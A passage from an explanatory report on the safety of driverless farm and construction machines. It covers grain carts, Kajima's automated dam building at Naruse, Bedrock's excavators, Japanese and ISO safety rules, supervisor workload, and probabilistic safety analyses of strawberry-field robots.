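3. When the tank needs emptying, the driver calls the cart, which can approach from the front or the rear. It reuses earlier wheel tracks where it can, so as to compact less soil.
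4. Sensors on the combine and the tractor keep the cart under the auger as the machines move together.
5. The driver sends the cart back to a waiting point or, if it is full, to the place where trucks load. A person has to operate the cart to unload it into a truck.

John Deere's Auto Unload, a rival product, automates only the fourth step. A camera on the auger tracks how full each part of the cart is, and the system moves the tractor slightly forward or backward to fill the cart evenly. The combine driver sees the camera's view and a map of the grain level. The people driving still decide when to summon the cart and when to send it away.

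OutRun dispatches a cart on request, and the combine driver decides when to call it. At first the driver had no real choice of cart, because each kit worked with one combine. According to PTx Trimble's *Autonomous Retrofit Kit*, any number of harvesters in a field can now call the closest cart, and so can truck drivers and others with access to the app. This makes OutRun a shared service, like the strawberry robots. If two drivers want the same cart, one has to wait, and PTx Trimble does not explain who gets priority.

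The driver can also order a cart to follow the combine until the tank is full again. This removes most of the wait without any prediction, but makes the cart unavailable to other drivers who might need it. Peng suggests that predictive scheduling could also work for grain. If a combine regularly reported how full its tank was, the software could send a cart before the driver asked.

A combine driver who uses OutRun also supervises the tractor, positioning it and responding to its alerts while steering the combine and watching the crop. PTx Trimble says this saves labour because the person who used to drive the tractor can feed livestock, drive a truck or run the grain dryer, but it gives no measurements of the combine driver's workload. By comparison, the strawberry robots require little more from their users than two button presses per tray.

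### What farmers can buy

As early as 2014, AgWired's *Kinze Adds Features to Autonomous Harvest System* reported that Kinze, an Iowa manufacturer, had just finished field tests of driverless carts that could serve several combines.

In September 2025, PTx Trimble was selling OutRun, its grain cart kit, through its dealers for certain John Deere tractors built since 2014, for a one-time hardware price and an annual fee. The kit worked in maize, soybeans, wheat and most small grains. Glacier FarmMedia's *OutRun tillage automation system released* reports that it has since become available for Fendt 900 tractors and can also do tillage. AGCO's *PTx Trimble OutRun Autonomy Now Runs at Night* (2026) announced night operation on 1 December. A later section covers the additional limits that Californian farmers face on driverless tractors.

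The strawberry robots are still at the research stage, and the parts for each one cost about $10,000. UC Davis reports that at least one company was evaluating the technology, and the University of California's *Crop Transportation Robot* lists a patent application published in June 2025. The researchers want robots that collect from several pickers on one trip, which would make each robot more useful but complicate scheduling.

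### People near the tractor

OutRun needs sensors that can detect people because it can travel at up to 15 miles per hour (6.7 m/s), more than four times as fast as the strawberry robots, and a tractor with a loaded cart weighs tens of tonnes. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *A Look at AGCO's Autonomous Grain Cart* (2024) describes a radar that measures how fast objects move and a laser scanner that measures how far away they are, both of which work without daylight.

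The tractor slows down when its sensors detect an object and stops if the object stays in the way. It waits for moving obstacles to pass and alerts the combine driver if necessary. It also stays inside the boundary that the farmer has set. It has an emergency button on each side, within reach of a person standing beside it but not of someone in its path. PTx Trimble's description gives no performance level for the automatic stop and no figures on how reliably the sensors detect a person, for example in dust or beside standing maize.

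People are most likely to be near the tractor where the trucks load, because someone has to take over the cart there. As with the excavator in the first section, changing people's jobs changes who faces the danger. If the farm has moved its former tractor driver to a truck, for example, that person no longer sits in the cab but may approach the tractor on foot several times an hour.

OutRun connects through Starlink, a satellite internet service. PTx Trimble does not describe what the tractor does if the connection fails. Stopping would be the obvious response in an open field. But if the tractor stopped while unloading a moving combine, the combine would keep going with grain pouring from the auger, and its driver would have to shut off the flow and steer clear at once. A farmer would want to know before the harvest whether the tractor stops immediately, finishes unloading first or continues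 to its last destination, and whether its sensors can still stop it for a person in its path when the tablet can't.

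## Driverless earthmoving at the Naruse Dam and on American sites

A driverless grain cart usually works in a nearly empty field. An earthmoving site has more machines and often more people. Contractors can keep people out of the machines' area, or let them work there and rely on the machines to stop in time. The construction company Kajima keeps people out at the Naruse Dam in northern Japan. Bedrock Robotics, which makes the excavators described in the first section, lets other crews work around its machines.

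The Naruse Dam is in a mountain village in Akita Prefecture. According to *What is Naruse Dam?*, by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, it is 114.5 m high and 755 m long at the crest, with a volume of 4.85 million cubic metres. Snow stops work for about half the year, so the contractors have to build quickly in the other half. The main material is CSG, a mixture of cement, sand and gravel. Trucks carry it onto the dam, bulldozers spread it in layers and vibrating rollers compact it. This cycle hardly varies, which makes the job unusually easy to automate.

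### From a 12-hour plan to a truck's next trip

Kajima's system is called A4CSEL, pronounced "quad accel". Two Kajima engineers, 出石 and 浜本 (2024), explain in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション* that its planner comes from factory scheduling software. A user enters the area to fill, the number of machines and the thickness of each layer. The software divides the work into small tasks and looks for the best order with a genetic algorithm, the same type of search as in the vineyard. It can judge plans by time, cost and safety, though the article does not define the safety score.

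Computing a 12-hour plan for about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks takes roughly ten minutes. The York planner took days to plan 13 tasks, but it also calculated each plan's probability of success.

Once a simulation confirms that the plan is feasible, a control program releases the tasks one by one, in order and only when the area is free. It also monitors every machine for delays and faults. Another program works out the routes. The machines themselves correct small errors, such as a load that lands slightly off target.

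The plan fixes the dumping points in advance, but the trucks get their assignments during the work. *CSG ダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (石川, 高木 and colleagues, 2024), a Kajima paper on the trucks, describes the steps.

1. Three conveyor lines bring CSG to the dam, at up to about 900 cubic metres an hour in total. From the material on the belts and in the hoppers, the software predicts to the second when each line can fill a truck.
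2. It sends an empty truck to the line that will be ready first.
3. Once the truck is full, it reverses for up to 600 m to its dumping point, where a bulldozer takes over. Reversing saves the time and distance of turning round, but people would find it very hard to drive this way.

The published design has no step for a person to approve each trip, so the software has the highest of the four grades of decision authority. A reallocation only sends a driverless truck to a different place inside an area without people, so nobody's exposure to danger changes and the risk assessment still holds.

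The software also keeps the trucks apart. It predicts where each will be in a few seconds and slows or stops a truck if its safety margin would overlap another's. The set stopping distance is 15 m, about one and a half truck lengths. Where routes cross, the first truck to arrive goes through and the others wait.

The loading equipment blocks satellite signals, which can increase the error in a truck's position from 2 cm to as much as 3 m. The trucks therefore estimate their position from their speed and rate of turn while they are under it. The trucks did not collide with one another in a total of three and a half months of use. This is a fairly short record, since even on the busiest day they worked only about four hours and carried 47 loads.

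### Three people and 14 machines

Since the 2023 financial year, three people have run 14 driverless trucks, bulldozers and rollers from a control room in Odawara. Iwate Prefecture's *美しい県土づくりＮＥＷＳ 2025年７月号* (2025), a newsletter about a visit to the dam, puts the control room 400 km away. Kajima calls them IT pilots, but they are supervisors in the sense used here. They set the machines to work and watch them in shifts, day and night, while the software chooses each truck's next trip. The two Kajima papers do not explain whether a pilot can overrule a single trip assignment, or how long that would take.

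Some work is too irregular for the system. For example, an operator in Odawara remotely controls the excavators that trim the edges of the dam.

Kajima gives two figures for the labour it saves on hauling. *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), Kajima's entry for an industry award, reports that one person does work that would otherwise need 11. According to 石川 and colleagues, the saving is at most six people. The first figure compares the system with trucks that drive all the way to the mixing plant, so part of the saving comes from the 800 m conveyor. The second is a better measure of the labour saved by driverless trucks, because it compares the system with the earlier arrangement at Naruse, where people drove the trucks on the dam. Kajima does not say whether either figure accounts for the staff who maintain the machines and software.

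The contractors placed 281,000 cubic metres of material in May 2023, a Japanese monthly record for dams. The previous record, which they set in October 2022 when people still drove the trucks, was the first new one since the Kurobe Dam in 1960. On the best layers, driverless machines covered 98% of the area, but this doesn't mean they did 98% of the labour. The company's own account, by 出石 and 浜本, also reports no accidents at Naruse from 2020, when full use began, to mid-2024.

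### Rules for the exclusion zone

In March 2024, Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT) published standard safety measures for automated construction, *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0*, which divide a site into areas.

| Area | Who or what may be there |
|---|---|
| Unmanned area | Driverless machines; people only under an agreed entry procedure |
| Restricted area | Normally nobody; it surrounds the unmanned area and must be wide enough to contain a machine that moves unexpectedly |
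| Relay zone, at the edge of the restricted area | Crewed machines for a short time, such as trucks that come to load; drivers stay in their cabs and nobody enters on foot |
| Manned area | People and crewed machines, but normally no driverless ones |

The unmanned and restricted areas together form the exclusion zone. A strong fence or suitable terrain can replace the restricted area. The contractor may move the boundaries as work proceeds, but must first tell everyone concerned what will change and when.

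Every driverless machine needs an emergency stop, preferably with more than one way to trigger it. It must also stop by itself if it loses contact with the system that manages it. Someone must check its surroundings before it moves again, even if the connection has returned. The ministry only recommends that contractors consider sensors to detect people. That recommendation makes sense if the zone is empty, but it leaves less protection for someone who walks in by mistake.

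The measures are guidance, and a contractor can substitute others that reduce the risk as much. MLIT's *建設機械施工の自動化・自律化について* explains that before common rules existed, each contractor had to present its own measures to the local labour inspectors and get their agreement.

The ministry then tried the rules on four projects, including the dam and its quarry. MLIT's *本年度の取り組みについて* reports that Naruse complies with them. The dam's machines have sensors and emergency stops, and they use one another's positions to avoid contact. Contractors on the four projects said they followed most of the rules. But the ministry, which owns the dam, relied mainly on questionnaires and interviews and visited only some of the sites. A proposed revision would require machine suppliers, as well as contractors, to carry out a risk assessment.

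### Going in to refuel, repair or measure

Machines need fuel and repairs, and someone may have to measure the finished surface. MLIT requires contractors to plan for refuelling, inspections, breakdowns and changes of attachment, and to set out how people and machines enter and leave the area. For example, if someone drives a machine in, the procedure should specify where that person gets out and switches it to driverless mode.

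Kajima's papers do not describe the procedure at Naruse, but the Japan Federation of Construction Contractors has described general practice to a labour ministry panel. MHLW's *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ* (2026), the panel's interim report, records that workers switch off a machine's engine before they approach it. If several driverless machines are working together, the crew stops all of them, and people go in only after the machines nearby have definitely stopped.

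This is safe, but it stops machines that could keep working. Stopping all 14 machines for a ten-minute repair loses 140 minutes of machine time, compared with ten minutes if only the broken machine stops. A crew that is behind schedule may be tempted to stop only that one. A contractor could reduce the lost time by bringing machines out of the zone to refuel or by dividing the site into smaller zones. The machines at Naruse also send back data on the finished work while they operate, which may reduce the need for surveyors to enter.

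The labour panel proposes judging the risk of a zone by three factors: how likely people are to get in (or machines to get out), how likely harm would then be, and how severe it would be. Marking out the zone would not be enough to treat it as safe. People are more likely to get in if the barrier is a rope and a sign rather than a wall, or if the site is in a town rather than on a remote mountain. A contractor that wants to rely on the zone alone would need an independent assessment of it. These are proposals for future rules and guidelines, which the panel expects to differ by type of machine.

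### Bedrock's excavators among other crews

In mid-August 2026, Bedrock began paid work using excavators with no one in the cab. Oitzman lists three customers: Sundt Construction at a water treatment plant in Nevada, Champion Site Prep on an earthmoving job of several million cubic yards in Texas, and Zachry Construction on a project of 1.2 million cubic yards. The excavators clear earth, dig and fill, and make rough cuts before more detailed work.

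The volumes are for whole projects. The Rundown's *Bedrock's autonomous excavators target construction's operator shortage* notes that Bedrock has not established how much of the work its machines have done. In an interview in *Bedrock Robotics Excavator*, Kevin Peterson, the company's chief technology officer, said the machines did 10% of the work on an earlier job with human supervision.

Bedrock has so far deployed only excavators, so people probably still drive the trucks, as they did on that job. The reports on the August projects do not confirm this.

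It is also unclear who supervises the machines. According to Peterson, an excavator monitors its own progress and will "call home" if it gets stuck. Bedrock says that remote help is rarely necessary, but it does not say who answers the calls, where those people are or how many excavators each person handles.

Bedrock uses no physical barriers between the excavators and other work. According to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), the automatic stop responds to an "unauthorised object" as well as to a person. A truck has to come within reach of the bucket to be loaded, so the software must treat that truck as authorised while still stopping for a pickup or a person on foot in the same place.

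Once the area is clear, the excavator starts again without human approval. This saves time, but the sensors must detect anyone who approaches and keep detecting them while they are nearby. If a worker crouches beside the tracks to pick up a tool and the sensors lose them, the excavator could start swinging again. Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture's *A4CSEL* describes a similar automatic restart at Naruse, but people there should not be near a working machine.

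| | Naruse Dam | Bedrock's sites |
|---|---|---|
| People near working machines | no, the contractors stop the machines first | yes |
| Who assigns the work | software, from a plan based on people's instructions | a site manager sets the initial plan |
| Main protection | exclusion zone | automatic stop and geofence |
| Other ways to stop | emergency stop, sensors, loss of contact | remote staff exist, but their power to stop a machine is not public |
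| Machines per supervisor | 14 for three people | not public |

Almost everything known about the safety of Bedrock's machines comes from the company itself, including its descriptions of the automatic stop and the restart and its claim that people rarely need to intervene. The Rundown suggests that the company should publish operating hours, incidents and near misses. It would also help to know how often the sensors miss a person and how far the bucket travels before it stops.

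Japanese contractors have automated the same job with more separation between people and machines. In one of the ministry's four trials, at a tunnel in Ishioka, a driverless excavator loads earth into trucks driven by people, and the contractor has marked out unmanned areas and relay zones. The labour panel would not count a fixed distance around a moving machine as a zone, so it would treat Bedrock's arrangement as shared work, which needs stricter safeguards.

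A contractor can also combine both kinds of protection. The start-up in the EU-OSHA study mentioned in the first section uses a geofence and a proximity radar, along with physical barriers and wired and wireless emergency stops around the site.

Bedrock next aims to have excavators, bulldozers and trucks work together. CapitalG, one of its investors, imagines a contractor asking for a finished foundation site and leaving the software to organise the machines. The software would then assign tasks much as it does at Naruse, but with people nearby. It would therefore have to track where they are working as well as which machines are free.

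### How many machines one person can supervise

The number depends on how long a machine can work alone and how long it takes to help it. Suppose a machine works for an average of A minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes H minutes. Each machine then needs H minutes of the supervisor's time in every A + H minutes, so the most that one person can handle is

N = (A + H) / H = A/H + 1

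Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. If an excavator works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, N is 35/5, or 7. (These times are invented, because neither Kajima nor Bedrock has published its own.)

Seven is possible only if the machines need help one after another. In practice, two may get stuck at the same time, and one has to wait. The table uses a standard queueing model with the same average times, in which machines need help at random and some interventions take longer than others.

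| Machines | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help | Time with two or more machines stopped | Work done, in full-time machines | Work done if all stop during each intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 0.7 min | 4% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 53% | 2.7 min | 22% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 81% | 7.9 min | 60% | 4.9 | 3.2 |

With seven machines, each one waits almost eight minutes for five minutes of help. Going from four machines to seven adds less than two machines' worth of work.

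The last column applies a proposal from the labour panel. A supervisor who takes remote control of one machine cannot properly watch the others, so the panel wants the supervisor to hand the others to a colleague or stop them safely. If no colleague is available, seven machines do only as much work as four did under the looser rule. The panel would also limit a remote operator to one machine at a time. It sets no fixed limit on how many machines a supervisor may watch, because the right number depends on the machines and the risk.

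Some problems, such as a network failure, affect every machine at once. If one person has to spend five minutes on each of seven machines, the last one waits half an hour. Sharing the work shortens the wait. Three people looking after 14 machines together, an average of nearly five each, would reach the last one after 20 minutes. The repetitive work at Naruse probably also lets machines run alone for longer than they could on a busy site.

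The number of machines per person can be misleading too. At another Kajima project, near Sendai, one person in Odawara managed six machines, but only two of them, a bulldozer and a roller, were driverless. The other four were trucks with their own drivers.

The formula assumes that a machine can wait safely for help. Eight minutes is too long to wait when a person is behind a reversing truck, so the truck has to stop by itself or someone nearby has to stop it. A supervisor with many machines may also lose track of what each is doing. Other sections cover experiments on this problem and supervisors' duties under European law.

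### ISO 17757 and collisions in mines

ISO 17757 is the international safety standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous earthmoving and mining machines. It covers the machines and their supporting systems, including positioning, communications, task planning and the supervisor's controls. It requires a risk assessment and ways to stop machines remotely. Machines should also respond safely to a loss of communication and show their current mode with lights or other signals. The site has to control access to the area where machines run without drivers, and train the people who work there. Under the standard, as under the Japanese rules, safety depends on how the site is run as well as on the machine.

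Mines have the most comparable accident record because they have used driverless haul trucks for well over a decade. In August 2014, a driverless truck collided with a water cart that had a driver at a mine in Western Australia. As the two approached each other, the truck followed its assigned route in the control system and turned across the cart's path at a junction. It detected the cart and reacted, but too late. The state's mining regulator found weaknesses in how the mine managed changes to the roads in the system. The cart's driver was also not fully aware of where the truck would turn.

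The causes of this collision could easily occur on a building site. The truck followed its assigned route, so the accident began with a planning decision that the other driver did not know enough about. Peterson has said that water trucks also drive up to Bedrock's excavators. Drivers on such sites need to know about a new assignment before a machine acts on it, particularly if software can change the plan within seconds.

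Accident rates are harder to transfer from mines to construction sites. Haul trucks travel on wide private roads, and mines can require every vehicle to carry equipment that reports its position. Construction sites have more people on foot, and subcontractors come and go. An excavator can also injure someone by swinging its bucket while parked, and data on haul truck accidents are of little use in estimating that risk. A report on one collision also doesn't include the hours of operation needed to calculate a rate.

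Naruse resembles a mine more than most construction sites do, with large trucks on private ground and few passers-by. Its exclusion zone rules out a collision like the one in 2014 as long as crewed vehicles stay outside. A collision could still happen if a service truck drives in for a repair and one of the 14 machines has not received the order to stop.

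## Safety analysis of robots that work among fruit pickers

An exclusion zone like the one at Naruse would not work in a strawberry row, because the robot has to come to the picker. The carriers in the trial near Lompoc had no sensors to detect people, so they relied on low weight, low speed and an estimated meeting place. From 2020 to 2022, a British project called MeSAPro examined what a robot needs to work safely among pickers. The Lincoln Centre for Autonomous Systems lists itself and Saga Robotics, the maker of the Thorvald robot, as the partners. The University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)* describes the final report as guidelines for farms where robots and people share a workspace.

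### How engineers build a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim that is narrow enough to check, such as "On this farm, the robot can collect trays from trained pickers without an unacceptable risk of injury." This claim names the task, the people and the place. Engineers then list the ways the claim could be false, choose a measure against each one and collect evidence that the measure works. They also write down their assumptions. If one of these stops being true, the argument no longer holds, even if the robot has not changed.

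MeSAPro's work provides many of the parts. One branch of a case for the carrier might look like this:

1. **Claim.** The robot does not hit a picker who is working in its row.
2. **Hazards.** It fails to detect the picker, loses track of them or misreads a hand signal.
3. **Measures.** It moves only when the nearest person in its path is more than 1.2 m away. It has lights and a voice to warn people, and it stops if it touches something.
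4. **Evidence.** Tests show how often the cameras miss a person among leaves and how far the robot travels before it stops. Records show who has had training.
5. **Assumptions.** Only trained pickers enter the row, and the robot cannot move sideways there.

Guevara, Khalid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots*, considered four uses of the Thorvald in polytunnels, the long plastic-covered tunnels where British growers raise soft fruit. The robot can carry trays, pick fruit with an arm, count fruit to forecast the yield, or treat plants with UV-C, a type of ultraviolet light that controls powdery mildew. The team left counting out of the calculations because it adds no hazards beyond those of the other three uses.

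The same robot needs very different protection in different uses.

| | Carrying trays | Treating plants with UV-C |
|---|---|---|
| People expected nearby | pickers who call the robot | nobody, though a visitor may wander in |
| Main hazard | a collision | injury to skin or eyes without any contact |
| Distance at which the robot must stop | 1.2 m | 7 m |
| A person in the next row | not at risk, because the robot cannot move sideways in a tunnel | at risk |
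| What the sensors must do best | track people and read gestures at close range | detect people more than 7 m away |

The robot can move sideways on the wider paths outside the tunnels, so a person walking beside it there is at risk even when it is only carrying trays.

### What MeSAPro assumed about people and sensors

Guevara and colleagues modelled each use in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker of the kind the York planner uses. In the model, people may or may not have had training. They may or may not notice a warning or signal what they are about to do, and they may walk towards the robot or away from it. The robot's sensors and warnings can also fail. The table shows some of the probabilities in the three sets of assumptions.

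| Assumed probability | Ideal | Regular | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot fails to detect in time a person 7 m away in its row | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| It fails to detect in time a person 1.2 m away in its row | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| It fails to detect a collision | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| An untrained person understands a visual warning | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A trained person understands it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

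All these numbers are assumptions, and the paper states that the research used no data. In the worst case, trained and untrained people have the same chance of understanding the lights, which seems too low for trained people or too high for everyone else.

For carrying and picking, failures at close range led to a probability of up to 93% that an operation would cause at least one injury, of any severity. For UV-C treatment, the probability was still around 41% when untrained people were present and detection failed no more than 10% of the time. Guevara and colleagues explain that a probability of 20% would mean an injury in one of every five operations, which no farm could accept.

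A fairly good detector can give such a bad result because each person who approaches is another chance for it to fail. If a detector misses 10% of the people who approach, and five people approach during the night, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. (The published model is more detailed, so the match with its figure is a coincidence.) Guevara and colleagues conclude that only trained people should be allowed near the robot.

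The model counts anyone who comes within 7 m of the lamps as injured, however briefly they stay. It also does not account for the robot's speed before a collision. The results are therefore better for finding weak points in the design than for predicting how many people will get hurt.

The Lincoln centre's trial evidence is a demonstration video of the robot, in tray-carrying mode, slowing and stopping around people. The centre also reports that engineers were adding the project's safety measures to the software on commercial Thorvald robots. The video shows that the robot can stop for someone, but measuring how often it fails to stop would take many encounters, in different light and among different crops. The paper discloses that one of its four authors owns shares in Saga Robotics, which is another reason to want independent tests.

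### Three state machines for one robot

Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied one hazard from MeSAPro's list more closely in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*. The robot treats strawberries with UV-C light at night, about once a week. When it moves from the end of one row to the next, a worker may be approaching from the side. If the robot first detects the worker less than 3.6 m away, it switches off the lamps too late.

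MeSAPro rated this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in likelihood, which makes it a high risk on its risk matrix. The designers tried to reduce the likelihood because a detector does not make the light any less harmful.

The study describes the situation with three state machines, each of which lists the conditions that something can be in and the rules for moving between them.

| Machine | States | What determines the next state |
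|---|---|---|
| Person | out of range; green zone (more than 7 m from the robot); yellow zone (3 to 7 m); red zone (under 3 m) | how likely the person is to keep approaching |
| Perception | nobody detected; person detected in green; person detected in yellow | where the person is and how accurate the detector is |
| Robot | moving along a row; changing rows; paused | it spends about ten times as long in rows as between them, and pauses when the detector reports a person |

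All three machines move forward in steps called ticks. A fourth machine only passes the ticks on to the others. If a person enters the green zone and is detected, the robot pauses. If the detector misses the person, they may walk on into the yellow zone, where it may still detect them. If it fails again and the person keeps walking, they reach the red zone, and the model counts an injury if the robot is changing rows at that moment.

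Engineers draw these machines as diagrams, and a program called RoboTool translates them into PRISM's language. The researchers then asked PRISM two questions. The first was

P=? [F (person in red zone ∧ robot changing rows ∧ ticks = t)]

This query computes the probability that the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows at step t. The other query showed that the model could never deadlock, meaning reach a state with no way out. That result gives some reassurance that the model has no basic errors, but it does not show whether the real robot could get stuck.

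### A better detector or a better warning

The study compares three detectors and three kinds of visitor. An average detector detects a person 40% of the time in the green zone and 70% of the time in the yellow zone. A high-performance detector does so 99% of the time in both zones.

| Detector | Probability of injury | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None, or not working | above 0.1 | – |
| Average | above 0.01 | 10 times |
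| High-performance | about a hundredth of the figure with no detector | 100 times |

Adam and colleagues equate these reductions with safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2, which are grades in the general standard IEC 61508 for how far a safety function reduces risk. To claim either level for a real detector, a manufacturer would also have to show that the hardware and software meet the standard's other requirements.

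In the model, warnings change only the person's chance of approaching. The last column is the product of the other three and gives the chance that the person walks straight in from outside.

| Visitor | Enters green zone | Goes on to yellow | Goes on to red | Walks straight in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to reach the robot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less aware of the danger | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
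| Aware of the danger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

Greater awareness reduced the probability of injury with every detector, but not to an acceptable level. Adam and colleagues conclude that improving the detector matters more.

That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs, which the researchers chose themselves without citing measurements. They assume that even a visitor who knows the danger goes from the yellow zone to the red one three times in ten, which is surprisingly often near a lamp that can injure the eyes. If the figure were three in a thousand, warnings would look much better. A detector that is 99% accurate in an office may also do worse in a wet polytunnel at night. The comparison leaves out a locked door with a switch that turns off the lamps when the door is opened, which may well be cheaper than either warnings or a detector.

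The probabilities are hard to compare with a performance level because each one applies to a single tick, and the study does not give the length of a tick. They also do not cover people who reach the red zone while the robot is moving along a row.

The two models also use different distances for where the danger begins. Guevara and colleagues treat a person 5 m from the lamps as already injured, while Adam and colleagues place that person in the yellow zone, unharmed. The actual distance depends on how strong the light is and how long someone stays in it, and neither model includes the length of exposure. A farm would need to determine the actual distance before using either set of results to decide where people may work.

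### From a hazard to a performance level

*A Risk-Informed Design Framework for Functional Safety System Design of Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) analyses a vineyard tractor that a person can drive or that can drive itself. It divides the tractor and its surroundings into four hazard zones: the base that moves it, the front where tools attach, the electrical system, and the area around the tractor.

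For each zone, they listed the tasks and the functions each task needs. To drive itself through a vineyard, for example, the tractor must perceive its surroundings, plan a path and control its motor. They then applied three guide words to each function to find out how it could go wrong.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | the function is missing | fog leaves the camera with no usable picture |
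| Part of | it works only partly | the lidar, a laser scanner, misses some obstacles |
| Other than | something else happens | the tractor starts driving itself before the operator has got off |

The last example is a danger that comes from the reallocation itself. Handing the driving from a person to a machine takes a few seconds, and this change may be unsafe even if both modes of driving are safe.

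The next step was a fault tree, which traces an event to avoid, called the top event, back to the faults that could cause it, alone or together. The top event here is a failure of the navigation system while the tractor drives itself near a farmer working in the field. A minimal cut set is a set of one or more faults that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any fault were removed. The tree has 18 minimal cut sets, of which three are single faults and 15 are pairs.

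Wu and colleagues graded the pairs by severity (S), exposure (E) and the chance of avoiding harm (C) under ISO 25119, the farm-machinery counterpart of ISO 13849-1.

| Pairs of faults | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required performance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | S2, severe | E2, occasional | C3, generally not possible | b |
| 3 | S3, possibly fatal | E2, occasional | C3, generally not possible | c |

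The strictest result applies, so the navigation system needs level c.

The grading leaves out the three single faults, although these probably matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that each fault has a 1% chance of occurring on a given day. If faults are independent, each pair has a 0.01% chance, and the 15 pairs together have about a 0.15% chance. The three single faults together have about a 3% chance, which is 95% of the total. A pair can also be as likely as a single fault if one cause produces both faults, as when fog affects the camera and the lidar at the same time.

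To improve the system, designers must either remove a fault or make sure it cannot cause a failure by itself. This creates requirements for the machine and for the people who use it.

| Demand on | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hardware | an independent emergency stop with a stated maximum response time and stopping time; lidar as well as a camera |
| Software | a check of each series of images for blur, brightness, contrast and noise, which disables driverless mode if the images are unusable |
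| Operator | setting a speed limit to suit the weather; calibrating the sensors; following instructions that include diagrams and come in several languages |

The tractor's safety therefore depends partly on a person choosing the right speed in the rain. An allocator that gives this job to someone new changes part of the safety system, even though the tractor is the same.

As with the excavator in the first section, the required level also depends on how work is divided between people and robots. Exposure rating E2 suits a farmer who is occasionally near the tractor, but not a pruning crew that works in the same rows every day. If an injury could be fatal and people generally cannot avoid it, one step up in exposure raises the required level from c to d, and two steps raise it to e.

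Wu and colleagues analysed only the body of the tractor. They left out attachments, such as sprayers, and the chemicals in them, so an order to swap tools can take the tractor outside the scope of the analysis.

### What ISO 18497 asks of farm machines

ISO 18497 is the international standard for this kind of machine. Its four-part edition, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), replaced a single document from 2018. The tractor study, published in 2025, still cites the 2018 edition.

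Part 1 covers the design of partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machines. It requires manufacturers to deal with the following matters:

- whether an operator is present, and how the machine starts
- the machine's states and modes, and how lights and sounds indicate them
- protection against hitting obstacles, including people
- the zone in which the machine may operate without a driver
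- monitoring, and what happens after a fault
- alarms, labels and information for users, including the risks that remain.

Part 2 of the standard covers systems that protect against obstacles, part 3 covers operating zones, and part 4 covers ways of checking that a machine meets the requirements. The 2024 edition does not use the six levels of automation used for cars. ISO considers farm machines too varied for those levels, since the risk depends on what a machine is doing and where people are, as well as on how much it does by itself. The standard sets general principles, and any more specific standard for a type of machine takes precedence.

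According to the final draft, part 1 applies to machines "used in a specified way" and to misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. ISO excludes forestry, driving on public roads and machines made before publication. None of part 1's design principles covers task allocation. If planning software sends a machine to do a job that its manufacturer did not specify, the farm cannot use the manufacturer's compliance with the standard to show that the job is safe.

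A manufacturer could still count some reallocations as foreseeable misuse. For example, on a farm that uses one Thorvald robot for two jobs, someone will eventually send it to treat plants while pickers are still in the next row.

### What to check before an unlisted assignment

Suppose an irrigation pipe bursts at 10 p.m., and the allocator sends a worker to repair it in a tunnel where the robot is treating plants with UV-C. The safety case for this treatment assumes that the tunnel is empty. The worker may have years of experience with the robot, but only when it carries trays and stops 1.2 m away.

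Before allowing this or any other assignment that the safety case does not list, someone has to check at least the following.

- **The task.** Does the analysis cover this machine doing this job with this attachment?
- **The people.** Who will be nearby, including in the next row, and what training have they had for this use of the machine?
- **The place.** Are the width, slope and surface within the limits of the analysis? Can the machine move sideways there?
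- **The conditions.** Do the sensors work well enough in this light and weather, and among this crop?
- **The exposure.** How long will each person be near the machine, counting all their tasks that day, and does this raise the required performance level?
- **The protection.** Is the tunnel still closed, does the emergency stop work and is the supervisor still watching?
- **The change itself.** Has the machine stopped, does everyone affected know about the new assignment and who will confirm that the area is clear before work restarts?

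Software can answer some of these questions from records, such as whether a worker is on the training list or which attachment is on the robot, but records don't show whether someone has propped the tunnel door open.

In the example, the robot can turn off its lamps and stop, the worker can mend the pipe and leave, and someone can check that the tunnel is empty before treatment resumes. The safety case could have included this simple procedure from the start, because burst pipes are not rare.

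### Approving, rechecking or asking

A farm can deal with reallocation in three ways.

| | Approve a fixed set beforehand | Recheck during work | Stop and ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed at the change | almost none | seconds, if the inputs are available | until someone answers |
| Main strength | engineers have time to examine each assignment | takes account of current conditions | can deal with something new |
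| Main weakness | blocks useful assignments that nobody thought of | no better than its model and its inputs | people may be absent, busy or too quick to agree |

An engineer can approve assignments in advance by category instead of examining every named person. Five tasks and four workers or machines already give 1,024 possible assignments, but there are far fewer categories. Guevara and colleagues built six models, one for each combination of three uses of the robot and two levels of training. Adding three kinds of place, such as a tunnel, a footpath and a collection point, would give at most 18 combinations. An allocator could then assign any trained picker to a tray-carrying robot in any tunnel that fits the description. This works as long as the categories include everything that affects the risk. The total time one person spends near robots, for example, depends on the whole day's assignments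 and needs a separate limit.

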